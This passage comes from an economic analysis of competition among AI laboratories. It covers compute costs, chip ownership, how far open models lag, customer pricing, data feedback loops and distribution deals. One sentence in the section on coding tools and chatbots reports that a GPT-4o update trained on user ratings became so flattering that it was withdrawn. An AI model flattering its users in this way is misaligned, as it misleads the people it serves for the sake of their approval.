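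Lenders have been willing to bet on that growth. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of investment in American data centres, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind these projects, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in early 2026. An unknown laboratory would probably find it much harder to borrow this much.

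### Why yesterday's frontier gets cheap

Better methods let a laboratory reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The cost of matching an old model after t years would then be

cost after t years = original cost ÷ 6^t

The slower estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite, in which the cost halves every eight months, gives a less dramatic fall.

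| Years later | Cost if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Cost if it halves every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $16.7 million | $35.4 million |
| 2 | $2.8 million | $12.5 million |
| 3 | $0.5 million | $4.4 million |

Chips also improve. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar rises about 30% a year, which would reduce the $2.8 million to about $1.6 million.

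So a startup or a university can afford to train a model that only the richest laboratories could have trained two years earlier. But the leader can use the better methods too. If it spends another $100 million, it gets a model that would have cost $3.6 billion with the old methods, and it is still spending 36 times as much as the startup. If the leader has meanwhile tripled its budget each year, it is spending $900 million, or 324 times as much.

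The startup may also have to pay more than $2.8 million, because the best methods aren't necessarily public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes that the company trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A startup whose methods were a year out of date would need $16.7 million.

Some methods also work much better in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A small laboratory would gain little from this design and might never discover the benefit at scale, because its experiments would be too small to show it.

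Kaplan's disclosure nevertheless makes today's frontier look more accessible than many people had assumed. Hundreds of large companies and many governments could pay $200 million for a training run, and Kaplan even thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on a single model. But these companies and governments lack the research that makes a run of that size sufficient. A competitor needs a few hundred million dollars if the results leak quickly, but may need to spend billions on its own research if they don't.

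### Who designs, makes and owns the chips

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That share is lower than the 90% Gambacorta and Shreeti reported, probably because Emberson's figure also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Google's chips have become a serious alternative to Nvidia's. Broadcom, which helps design and supply them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on TSMC of Taiwan to manufacture their chips, and more competition between chip designers does little to change that. In mid-2025 TSMC had about 70% of the world market for contract chipmaking, and a much larger share of the most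 advanced chips.

Ownership of the finished chips is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

| Owner | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
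| Oracle | 1 million | 5% |

Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the U.S. Federal Communications Commission, warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the three largest owners held about 55%. The shares in the table give an HHI of about 1,250, which means ownership is only moderately concentrated. In AI chip design, Nvidia's share of over 60% alone gives an HHI of at least 3,600.

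An entrant has fewer options than the table suggests, because it needs machines that someone will rent to it. Meta uses its own chips, and only about half of Google's chips go to its cloud business. Governments and universities are less of an alternative than they once were, since their share of AI supercomputers has fallen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that a leading system could cost $200 billion by 2030.

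Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Together they used only 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. But if their capacity quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. That would be close to Patel's forecast that the two labs will soon control most of the world's usable compute.

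The leaders couldn't keep quadrupling after that unless the whole industry grew as fast. Companies were already on course to spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that this spending would have to more than double every year to keep up. The leaders would probably have to slow down, which might give others time to catch up, but the leaders would by then hold most of the machines.

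The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Newer chips are also better suited to running agents. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) reports that demand has grown faster still. By May 2026, the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI suspects that purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the main reason. Higher prices hurt entrants more than established laboratories with long contracts at older prices.

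Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a rival laboratory, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. About 72% of the AI compute added since then has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

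The controls leave the American laboratories with fewer well-equipped rivals. They also give Chinese laboratories a reason to use less compute and to publish their weights, since customers can then run the models on machines the laboratories don't have. In China, the controls protect Huawei from competition with Nvidia. Smuggling weakens the controls somewhat. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, notes that trade data suggest about $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

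### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Chip companies have made similar deals. Forkast reports that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which will use two gigawatts of AMD's chips from 2027.

Suppose a cloud company buys $5 billion of shares in a laboratory, which spends the money renting the company's machines. If those machines cost $3 billion to provide, the company has acquired $5 billion of shares for $3 billion, and it can report $5 billion in sales. The laboratory gets machines it couldn't otherwise afford. Such deals helped OpenAI and Anthropic challenge much larger companies, so this kind of financing can make a market more competitive. But cloud companies decide which laboratories to support, and a laboratory that none of them supports starts at a disadvantage.

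The shares also protect the cloud company if profits move between layers. If it owns 20% of the laboratory and the rent goes up by $1 billion, it gains $1 billion in rent and loses $200 million as a shareholder. If competition among cloud companies cuts the rent by $1 billion, it gets $200 million back through its shares.

A cloud company's stake in a laboratory can also distort competition between laboratories. Suppose the company owns 20% of one laboratory and also supplies a second in which it owns nothing. Each $1 billion of profit that moves from the second laboratory to the first is worth $200 million to the cloud company, so it has a reason to give the first one better service. But it won't want to drive the second away if the rent it would lose is worth more than the gain on its stake. Google has so far been willing to supply Anthropic, although Anthropic's models compete with its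 own.

Laboratories can protect themselves by using several suppliers. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon to its cloud providers, and Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Both also want to own more of their machines, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Smaller laboratories have less to offer suppliers and are less able to make them compete for their business.

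### What a crash would do

Wheeler expects a collapse in AI investment to make the strongest companies stronger, as he thinks happened with the railways, unless regulators act first. When Jay Cooke's bank failed in 1873, more than a hundred American railroads went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed. After the 1893 crash, bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many bankrupt lines into a few large systems. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, describes a Brookings paper arguing that the AI boom is larger relative to the economy than the railroad boom was.

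Suppose a company borrows $8 billion to build a $10 billion data centre and owes its lenders $1.5 billion a year. In a crash, the rent it collects falls from $3 billion a year to $1 billion. The company can't pay its lenders, so they sell the data centre for $3 billion.

If Google or Microsoft buys it, a competitor disappears and Wheeler is right. But an independent buyer would have paid 70% less for the machines than the original owner did, and could rent them out cheaply to new laboratories. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) expects the possible buyers to include utilities and infrastructure funds. He compares the boom to the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use. Many went bankrupt, but the cheap capacity later helped internet companies grow.

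Who buys the data centre depends on who still has money. The largest cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on building, so they have less to spare than their size suggests. In a crash, though, they could stop building and buy their rivals' assets, because advertising, retail and business software would still bring in money. Startups and companies like CoreWeave depend much more on investors and lenders. Wheeler's outcome is therefore more likely in a general financial panic than in one that affects only a few indebted companies.

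Cheap machines would also help entrants for less time than cheap fibre did. Fibre can last for decades, but if computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, the same money will buy 3.7 times as much after five years. The buildings and power connections would keep their value longer than the chips.

Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also argues that a bust would probably not spread the benefits of AI as earlier busts spread those of other technologies, because today's infrastructure owners can take much more of the profit from the companies that depend on them than earlier owners could. It identifies open-weight models as a possible exception, because they would remain available if their developers went bankrupt, and the machines to run them would be cheap to rent in a glut.

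## How long a lead lasts: rival laboratories and open-weight models

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model available for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since the spring of 2024, the lead has usually changed hands within months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 4 was close behind.

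Customers also change models quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter accounted for about 60% of its tokens in December 2025, and that none of those models had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year. But after April, no new company joined the ten companies already offering closed models on OpenRouter, so the lead moved among a small group.

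A short lead can still be profitable if the market grows fast enough. In the earlier example, a laboratory spent $1 billion on a model, earned $200 million a month while it led, and lost $400 million because rivals caught up after three months. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) reports that companies' spending on AI more than quadrupled in a year, or about 41% every three months. If the laboratory's income grew at that rate and training still cost $1 billion, its next model would lose about $150 million and the one after that would make $200 million. For later models to become profitable this way, training costs would have to grow more slowly than the market.

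### The gap to open-weight models

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of repeated estimates. The gap is six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

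In September 2026 Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on how long a task a model can complete half the time. For closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can do tasks

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long

as the best open one. When the closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the open model can handle one of about seven hours. In the same data the open models' doubling time is only 3.9 months, which would close the gap within a year, but that is a lot to conclude from a small number of models.

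*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached the open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. On December 3 it was still the best open model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is shortest on the day of release and grows until a better open model comes out. If each new open leader starts 64 days behind and the next one comes out 90 days later, the average lag is 109 days.

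Open models are further behind in some skills. They trail by 6–7 months in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* finds a wider gap when the questions are secret (8–10 months) than when they are public (4–6 months). Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, in which case the gap in everyday work is wider than the usual figures suggest.

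### How followers catch up

A laboratory that is behind can invent better methods, copy other people's, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether these approaches can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

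A follower can take the lead only by inventing something. A shortage of compute gives it a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Others can copy an advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But even a follower that understands a new method immediately may need three months for a training run, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. The leader can also copy the follower, especially if the follower publishes its work.

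Training on a stronger model's answers helps followers more than leaders. When researchers trained smaller models on answers from DeepSeek's R1, one with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on hard science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Narrow skills seem easier to transfer this way than broad knowledge.

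R1 itself gives a rough idea of how much followers gain from all this. Epoch AI estimates, very tentatively, that training it took a tenth of the compute used for o1. By Raschka's measure, it was 130 days behind the frontier at release. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then waiting 130 days makes it

6^(130 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.9

times cheaper to match an existing model. That leaves a factor of about five for DeepSeek's own ideas and whatever it learned from others faster than the general trend. Epoch AI similarly guesses that training on a leader's answers can shrink a tenfold compute gap several times over, but not close it.

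### What could widen the gap

Leading laboratories increasingly train models by having them practise in simulated workplaces, where software checks whether they have finished a task correctly. A laboratory can keep these environments private even when it sells the finished model to everyone. A follower can collect the model's answers, but it still has to build its own environments and pay for the training.

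A laboratory can also keep its model private, or sell it only to selected customers, which makes it hard for anyone else to train on its answers. The published lags leave out such models. If a laboratory uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, an open model that appears to be 93 days behind is really about 153 days behind. Meanwhile, the laboratory's researchers can use the unreleased model to build the next one. Epoch AI expects this kind of help to become much more important in the next few years.

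Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, widening when a leading laboratory finds a new way to improve models and narrowing as others work out what it did. They distinguish three eras, based on larger training runs, reasoning and agents, and find that open models caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. So a sudden widening of the gap may not last. But three eras is a small sample, and a new method that depended on huge amounts of compute would be harder to copy than reasoning was.

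### What customers pay

Demirer and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how customers choose between open and closed models. They collected OpenRouter's public records of prices and use, and obtained data on individual companies from Microsoft's Azure cloud service for July 2023 to June 2025. They measured quality with an index based on eight tests. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to AI models. A shorter version by three of the four appeared in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026.

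In the paper's main comparison of 152 models, open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same test score (rounded to roughly 90% in the abstract). Even so, open models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025. Their share rose to 45% in August but fell back to a quarter by December, after programmers took up a cheap closed model from xAI.

They also estimated how customers respond to price when several hosts sell the same open model. The elasticity was −1.11, which means that a host that cut its price by 10% sold about 12% more tokens and took in about 1% more money. This is a very weak response for an identical product. In theory, a seller that maximises its profit sets its price so that

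(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity (ignoring the minus sign)

With an elasticity of 1.11, the price would be about ten times the marginal cost. Hosts of open models are unlikely to earn a markup that large, so customers probably respond to price much more over months than from day to day. The estimate also does not directly measure switching between open and closed models, since it covers only hosts of the same open model.

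The estimate does bear on whether cheaper tokens make customers spend more in total. When one host cuts its price, some of its extra sales come from other hosts. Demand across the whole market must therefore respond less to price than demand for a single host does. Its elasticity is probably below one, in which case a general price cut would reduce total spending at first. Demirer and colleagues don't rule out that total spending would rise in the long run, as companies find new uses for AI.

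Most companies rely on one main model. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the Azure customers used only one model in a given month, down from about three-quarters two years earlier. Most of those that used several still gave more than 90% of their work to one. But Azure offered few widely used models apart from OpenAI's in that period, so we can't tell from the data how loyal its customers would have been with a wider choice.

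### Why they pay it

Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers paid for a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored higher on tests. They estimated that switching in those cases would cut average prices by more than 70% and save customers about $25 billion a year across the market. The saving is real only if the tests measure everything the customers care about.

They probably don't. Open models do worse on secret tests, and Mozilla reports a large difference on professional office work. Its figures imply that graders would prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 about 63% of the time. A small difference in reliability can justify a much higher price if a person has to check the results. If each check costs $5, as in the earlier example, an open model that succeeds 80% of the time at 13 cents per attempt costs $6.41 per finished task, compared with $6.33 for a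 closed model that succeeds 90% of the time at 70 cents per attempt.

Integration seems to matter as well. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, only 17% said open models performed too poorly, while 27% complained about hardware costs, 24% about maintenance and 23% about difficult deployment. Teams were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into regular use than closed ones. Mozilla promotes open models, so it may prefer to blame the tools rather than the models, but these complaints are plausible. A company that buys a closed model pays someone else to deal with such problems.

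Trust is harder to judge. About a quarter of the developers mentioned security, privacy or legal compliance. But those who had given up on open models mentioned compliance no more often than those who still used them, so compliance concerns may keep companies from adopting open models more than they cause companies to abandon them.

Some customers do seem to stay with a supplier out of habit. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it took customers almost entirely from the previous Sonnet, not from other companies' models. Yet OpenAI's share of American companies' spending on models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, which would not have happened if most customers stayed out of habit. Unmeasured quality and the work of running a model therefore look like stronger explanations. Under either explanation, companies with large bills and their own engineers should switch first, because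 a saving of $500,000 a month can pay for a team to run open models.

### Counting tokens and counting dollars

In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, according to Mozilla. But by another widely quoted figure, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for 88% of American companies' use of models through direct connections (APIs).

The 88% comes from *2025*, a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Menlo surveyed about 500 American decision-makers on which models their companies used, weighted the answers by the size of the applications, and compared the results with the sellers' published accounts. It calls the result "usage", but explains in a footnote that the shares approximate dollars spent. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

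The 2026 edition puts the three companies' combined share even higher, as 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, reports.

| Share of companies' spending on models through APIs | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 9% |
| All three | 69% | 88% | 95% |

a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, however, puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each investor's survey ranks one of its own investments first. The surveys may also have covered different kinds of companies, and neither reliably shows which laboratory leads. In both, a few closed laboratories receive most of the money.

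Price explains much of the difference between the two kinds of count. In the 2026 survey, open models had 19% of the tokens, at an average of $0.13 per million, while closed models cost about $0.70. The open models' share of spending should then be

(0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

which is the share the survey found. A year earlier they had 11% of the tokens and 6% of the spending, so their share of use rose while their share of the money fell. It is less clear whose tokens these were. 岳 describes them as American companies' tokens, but 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) describes them as a platform's.

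OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because many are software developers who want to compare models, while large companies often buy directly from a laboratory or through their cloud provider. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of its tokens in November to agents, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent may reread its own work hundreds of times during one task, so cheap models doing long background jobs can dominate the token count. 吕 (2026) reports in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* that by the start of November, Chinese models had led American ones in OpenRouter's tokens for 27 consecutive weeks. This lead reflects a real change in what developers use, but it doesn't measure who earns the most.

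### Is the market becoming less concentrated?

Du's figures suggest that the market for model inference is becoming less concentrated. Its Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, with most of the fall, to 2,290, coming in the first two years. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. But the market still counts as highly concentrated under the current American merger guidelines.

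In a market labelled highly concentrated, the authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' market shares. If a company with 13% of the market bought one with 4%, the increase would be 2 × 13 × 4 = 104, so the merger would be presumed harmful.

Menlo's spending shares show the opposite trend, with concentration rising. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone contributed about 2,770 points to the HHI in 2025 and 4,070 in 2026. Both trends could be real, because Du estimated shares of the whole inference market, while Menlo estimated what American companies spent. Use may be spreading across more suppliers while the highest-paying customers move to two of them.

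A market can also look less concentrated than its parts. Demirer and colleagues found that on OpenRouter in 2025, the HHI was 3,000 to 5,000 in uses such as programming, health and marketing, and nearly 8,000 in translation. The HHI for all uses combined was much lower because different companies led in different uses. A programmer choosing a model may have only two or three serious options, even if the overall market has ten.

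### Free models as a limit on prices

Open models can limit the leaders' prices without winning many customers, as the free model did in the earlier example. A closed model's maker can charge at most the price of the open model plus whatever the extra quality is worth to the buyer.

The limit on what closed laboratories can charge depends on the price of the cheapest reliable host of an open model, rather than on the model's developer. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold, the first such increase for open models that Mozilla recorded. If a model's weights are public, other hosts with enough machines can undercut an increase like this. A chip shortage would raise every host's price, and closed laboratories could then charge more too.

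The limit also lasts only as long as someone keeps publishing good models. Jamison and Yu find that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the cost, so these releases depend on gains the companies hope to make later. Meta wants cheap models for its apps, and Amazon can rent out machines to run Ergo. Chinese laboratories can reach foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company but will run a Chinese model on American machines.

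The last motive has a weakness, because Moonshot pays to train Kimi while the companies that host it may collect much of the revenue. In 2026, 89% of what American companies spent on open models went to Chinese models, and 61% went to Kimi alone. But some of that money stays with American hosts that sell these models. One of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

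Companies sometimes change their minds about publishing model weights. The Chinese search company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed models. If the few companies near the frontier all stopped publishing their weights, the limit on the leaders' prices would weaken with every new closed model.

### Rules on releasing models

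Governments could end open releases even if companies wanted to continue. In 2026 the United States introduced an officially voluntary system that gives the government access to the most capable models before their release. A 30-day delay to each model under this system would leave the gaps between laboratories unchanged if all of them had to wait, but if only American laboratories did, foreign ones would gain a month on them, which is a third of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in December.

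Such a review would probably be harder for open models to pass. A laboratory can switch off a closed model if someone discovers a danger, but nobody can recall published weights, so officials have more reason to be cautious about open models. A laboratory with billions of dollars in sales can also easily pay $10 million for extra testing and lawyers, but a company that publishes its weights may earn too little from the model to justify the expense.

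A ban would have a larger effect. Mozilla reports that Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If the government banned only Chinese models, American companies' best open model would be Ergo, and they would be about six months behind the frontier instead of three. If it banned all new open releases, companies could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a year behind by September 2027.

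## Data and distribution as barriers to entry

An AI lab that matches the leaders' models may still struggle to win their customers. The leaders may have data the lab can't get, and their assistants may already be on the phones and office computers people use.

### Public text, private data and data from use

Laboratories trained their first chatbots mostly on public text, which a newcomer can also collect, although more websites now refuse permission. Laboratories also pay for private data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists 24 large deals. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years and the publisher Dotdash Meredith $16 million a year, while Google pays Reddit $60 million a year. These three deals cost about $126 million a year, a third of 1% of Anthropic's compute bill. Most licences are non-exclusive, so the owner can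 sell the same data to a newcomer. Laboratories can also pay experts to write new material. Mercor, which finds such experts, had revenue of about $450 million a year.

The third kind of data comes from use, such as the questions people ask, the corrections they make and whether a programmer keeps the code a model suggests. A newcomer has few users and can rarely buy this data, partly because buyers can't judge data without seeing it, and once they've seen it they can copy it.

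A company may also refuse to sell its data because the buyer could use it to replace the seller. Suppose a newcomer would earn $50 million from a market leader's usage data, but the leader would lose $200 million in profits by sharing it. The two could not agree on a price, even though copying the data costs almost nothing. Gans (2024) concludes in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* that market power in AI depends heavily on whether companies can trade data with each other.

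Gans separates training data, which a company needs to build a model, from input data, which the finished model needs for each answer. For example, a bank trains a fraud detector on old transactions, then gives it each new payment to check. Access to training data determines who can enter the market. In Gans's account, sharing input data changes how hard the existing companies compete but not how many there are.

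An AI assistant that can't see a user's calendar can't arrange her meetings, however good its training was. Google already holds the email, calendars and files of some 3 billion people. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that competition authorities overlook this advantage because they examine one product at a time. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) replies that data is rarely a lasting barrier and that early regulation could hold back innovation. The point about barriers seems right for public text and licensed archives, which newcomers can get, but less so for a person's email.

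### When a data loop protects the leader

More users can produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Google Maps works this way, because each driver's phone helps predict traffic for everyone. A smart thermostat also learns from use, but only about its own household.

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) shows when learning from customer data keeps a leading company ahead. In the paper's model, two companies compete on price year after year. Customers value each product for its own qualities and for what its maker has learned from past customers. Each company is willing to sell at a loss for a while if later profits from the data will cover that loss.

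Suppose learning eventually makes either product worth $10 a month more. The leader has finished learning, while the newcomer must serve the market for T years before it gets any benefit. If money next year counts for 90% of money this year, the newcomer wins only if its product is better in other ways by at least

$10 × (1 − 0.9^T)

If T is one year, an advantage of $1 is enough. If T is ten years, the newcomer needs $6.51.

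The loop therefore protects a leader best if more data keeps improving the product even when the leader already has a lot of data. If the improvement stops early, a much smaller company can soon learn enough to compete. The data must also be hard to replace. A newcomer that could buy or generate nine of the ten years of learning would again need an advantage of only $1. A company that learns more from each customer can also overtake a leader that has more data.

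The model probably understates how well the loop protects an AI leader, because the losing company in the model can wait for its chance without paying fixed costs, while a real laboratory has to keep paying for research.

Learning about one customer, as the thermostat does, gives that customer a reason to stay but doesn't attract new ones. Hagiu and Wright find that this kind of learning is also less profitable for the leader than learning that benefits everyone. Each customer knows that using the rival now would bring them better offers later, so the leader has to charge less to keep them.

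### Evidence from coding tools and chatbots

The coding tool Cursor, since renamed Grok Build, provides the clearest example of a loop. It suggests the next lines of code while a programmer types. In September 2025 the company reported that it was retraining this feature, often several times a day, on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

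That is a real improvement, but it may not require a huge user base. Cursor was handling more than 400 million of these requests a day, so a rival a tenth its size would still get more than 40 million. Cursor hasn't shown how much worse its feature would be with that many.

Data from chatbot users can be misleading. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o partly using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and the company later said the ratings had probably contributed to the problem. Laboratories still want the data, and that August Anthropic began asking ordinary Claude users for permission to train on their conversations.

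Synthetic data most reduces the advantage of having user data where software can check the answer. A laboratory can generate millions of programming problems with tests and train a model on them without any customers. DeepSeek used automatically checked problems to train R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 when ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. But automated tests can't measure whether a programmer wanted a suggestion at that moment or whether a worried patient understood an explanation, so user data should be more valuable for such tasks.

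The feedback loop from usage data so far seems to improve particular products more than it protects the leading models, since several new companies have reached the front. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years.

### ChatGPT's users and Google's

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from just over 800 million in October 2025. Alphabet reported a month later that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Both counts grew by about half. OpenAI's lead is larger than the difference between these figures, because a weekly count leaves out people who use the product only once or twice a month.

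OpenAI built this audience without owning a phone operating system, a browser or an office suite. Google had all three. Android runs on about 72% of the world's phones and Chrome has about 68% of the browser market, according to *The Inference Bottleneck*. Owning distribution has helped Google catch up with most competitors, but it didn't stop a newcomer's assistant from becoming the largest.

The comparison changes if it includes the AI summaries on Google's search page. They had more than 2 billion monthly users in early 2026, though many of those people were just searching and didn't choose an assistant. ChatGPT also grew while Google's chatbot was new and weaker. A company starting today would face two assistants that most people already know.

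### Defaults and bundles

The Bing experiment showed that many people keep whichever search engine their device starts with. AI companies are now competing to make their assistants the default on devices too. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company was paying Samsung a monthly sum to install Gemini on its phones. The court order in the search case lets such payments continue but bans exclusive deals for Gemini.

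Apple has instead used its position to offer other companies' models through its Siri assistant. It added ChatGPT in 2024 and announced in January 2026 that Google's Gemini models would underlie a new version of Siri. Because people will still talk to Siri, Apple keeps the customer relationship and could later change suppliers. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that the ChatGPT arrangement was exclusive and kept rivals from getting users' questions. That autumn, a Texas judge refused to dismiss the case.

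Bundling can have a similar effect in offices. Suppose a worker values a separate assistant at $35 a month and the one in her office software at $25. If the separate assistant costs $20 and the bundled one adds no charge, she gains $15 from the separate assistant and $25 from the bundled one, so she uses the bundled one even though she likes it less. Google has included Gemini in its business office plans since January 2025, when it raised their price slightly.

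Microsoft's experience suggests that owning the office suite isn't enough to win the market for AI assistants. *The Inference Bottleneck* puts Microsoft 365 at 450 million paid business seats, of which only 15 million, or 3%, had paid subscriptions to its Copilot assistant at the end of 2025. Copilot's share of people who pay for AI fell from 18.8% to 11.5% in the six months to January 2026. But Microsoft mostly sold Copilot to businesses as an expensive extra, so these figures don't show what would happen if every seat included it.

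Microsoft added Copilot to its household subscriptions and raised the price. Australia's consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that the company had told 2.7 million customers to accept the higher price or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper plan that had no Copilot. Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The dispute over WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, is the most advanced competition case about access for AI assistants. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms to shut out companies whose main service was AI, but kept its own assistant on WhatsApp. Until January 2026, people could also talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke there (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

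The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for them to stay in business. On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 15, 2025 (Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*).

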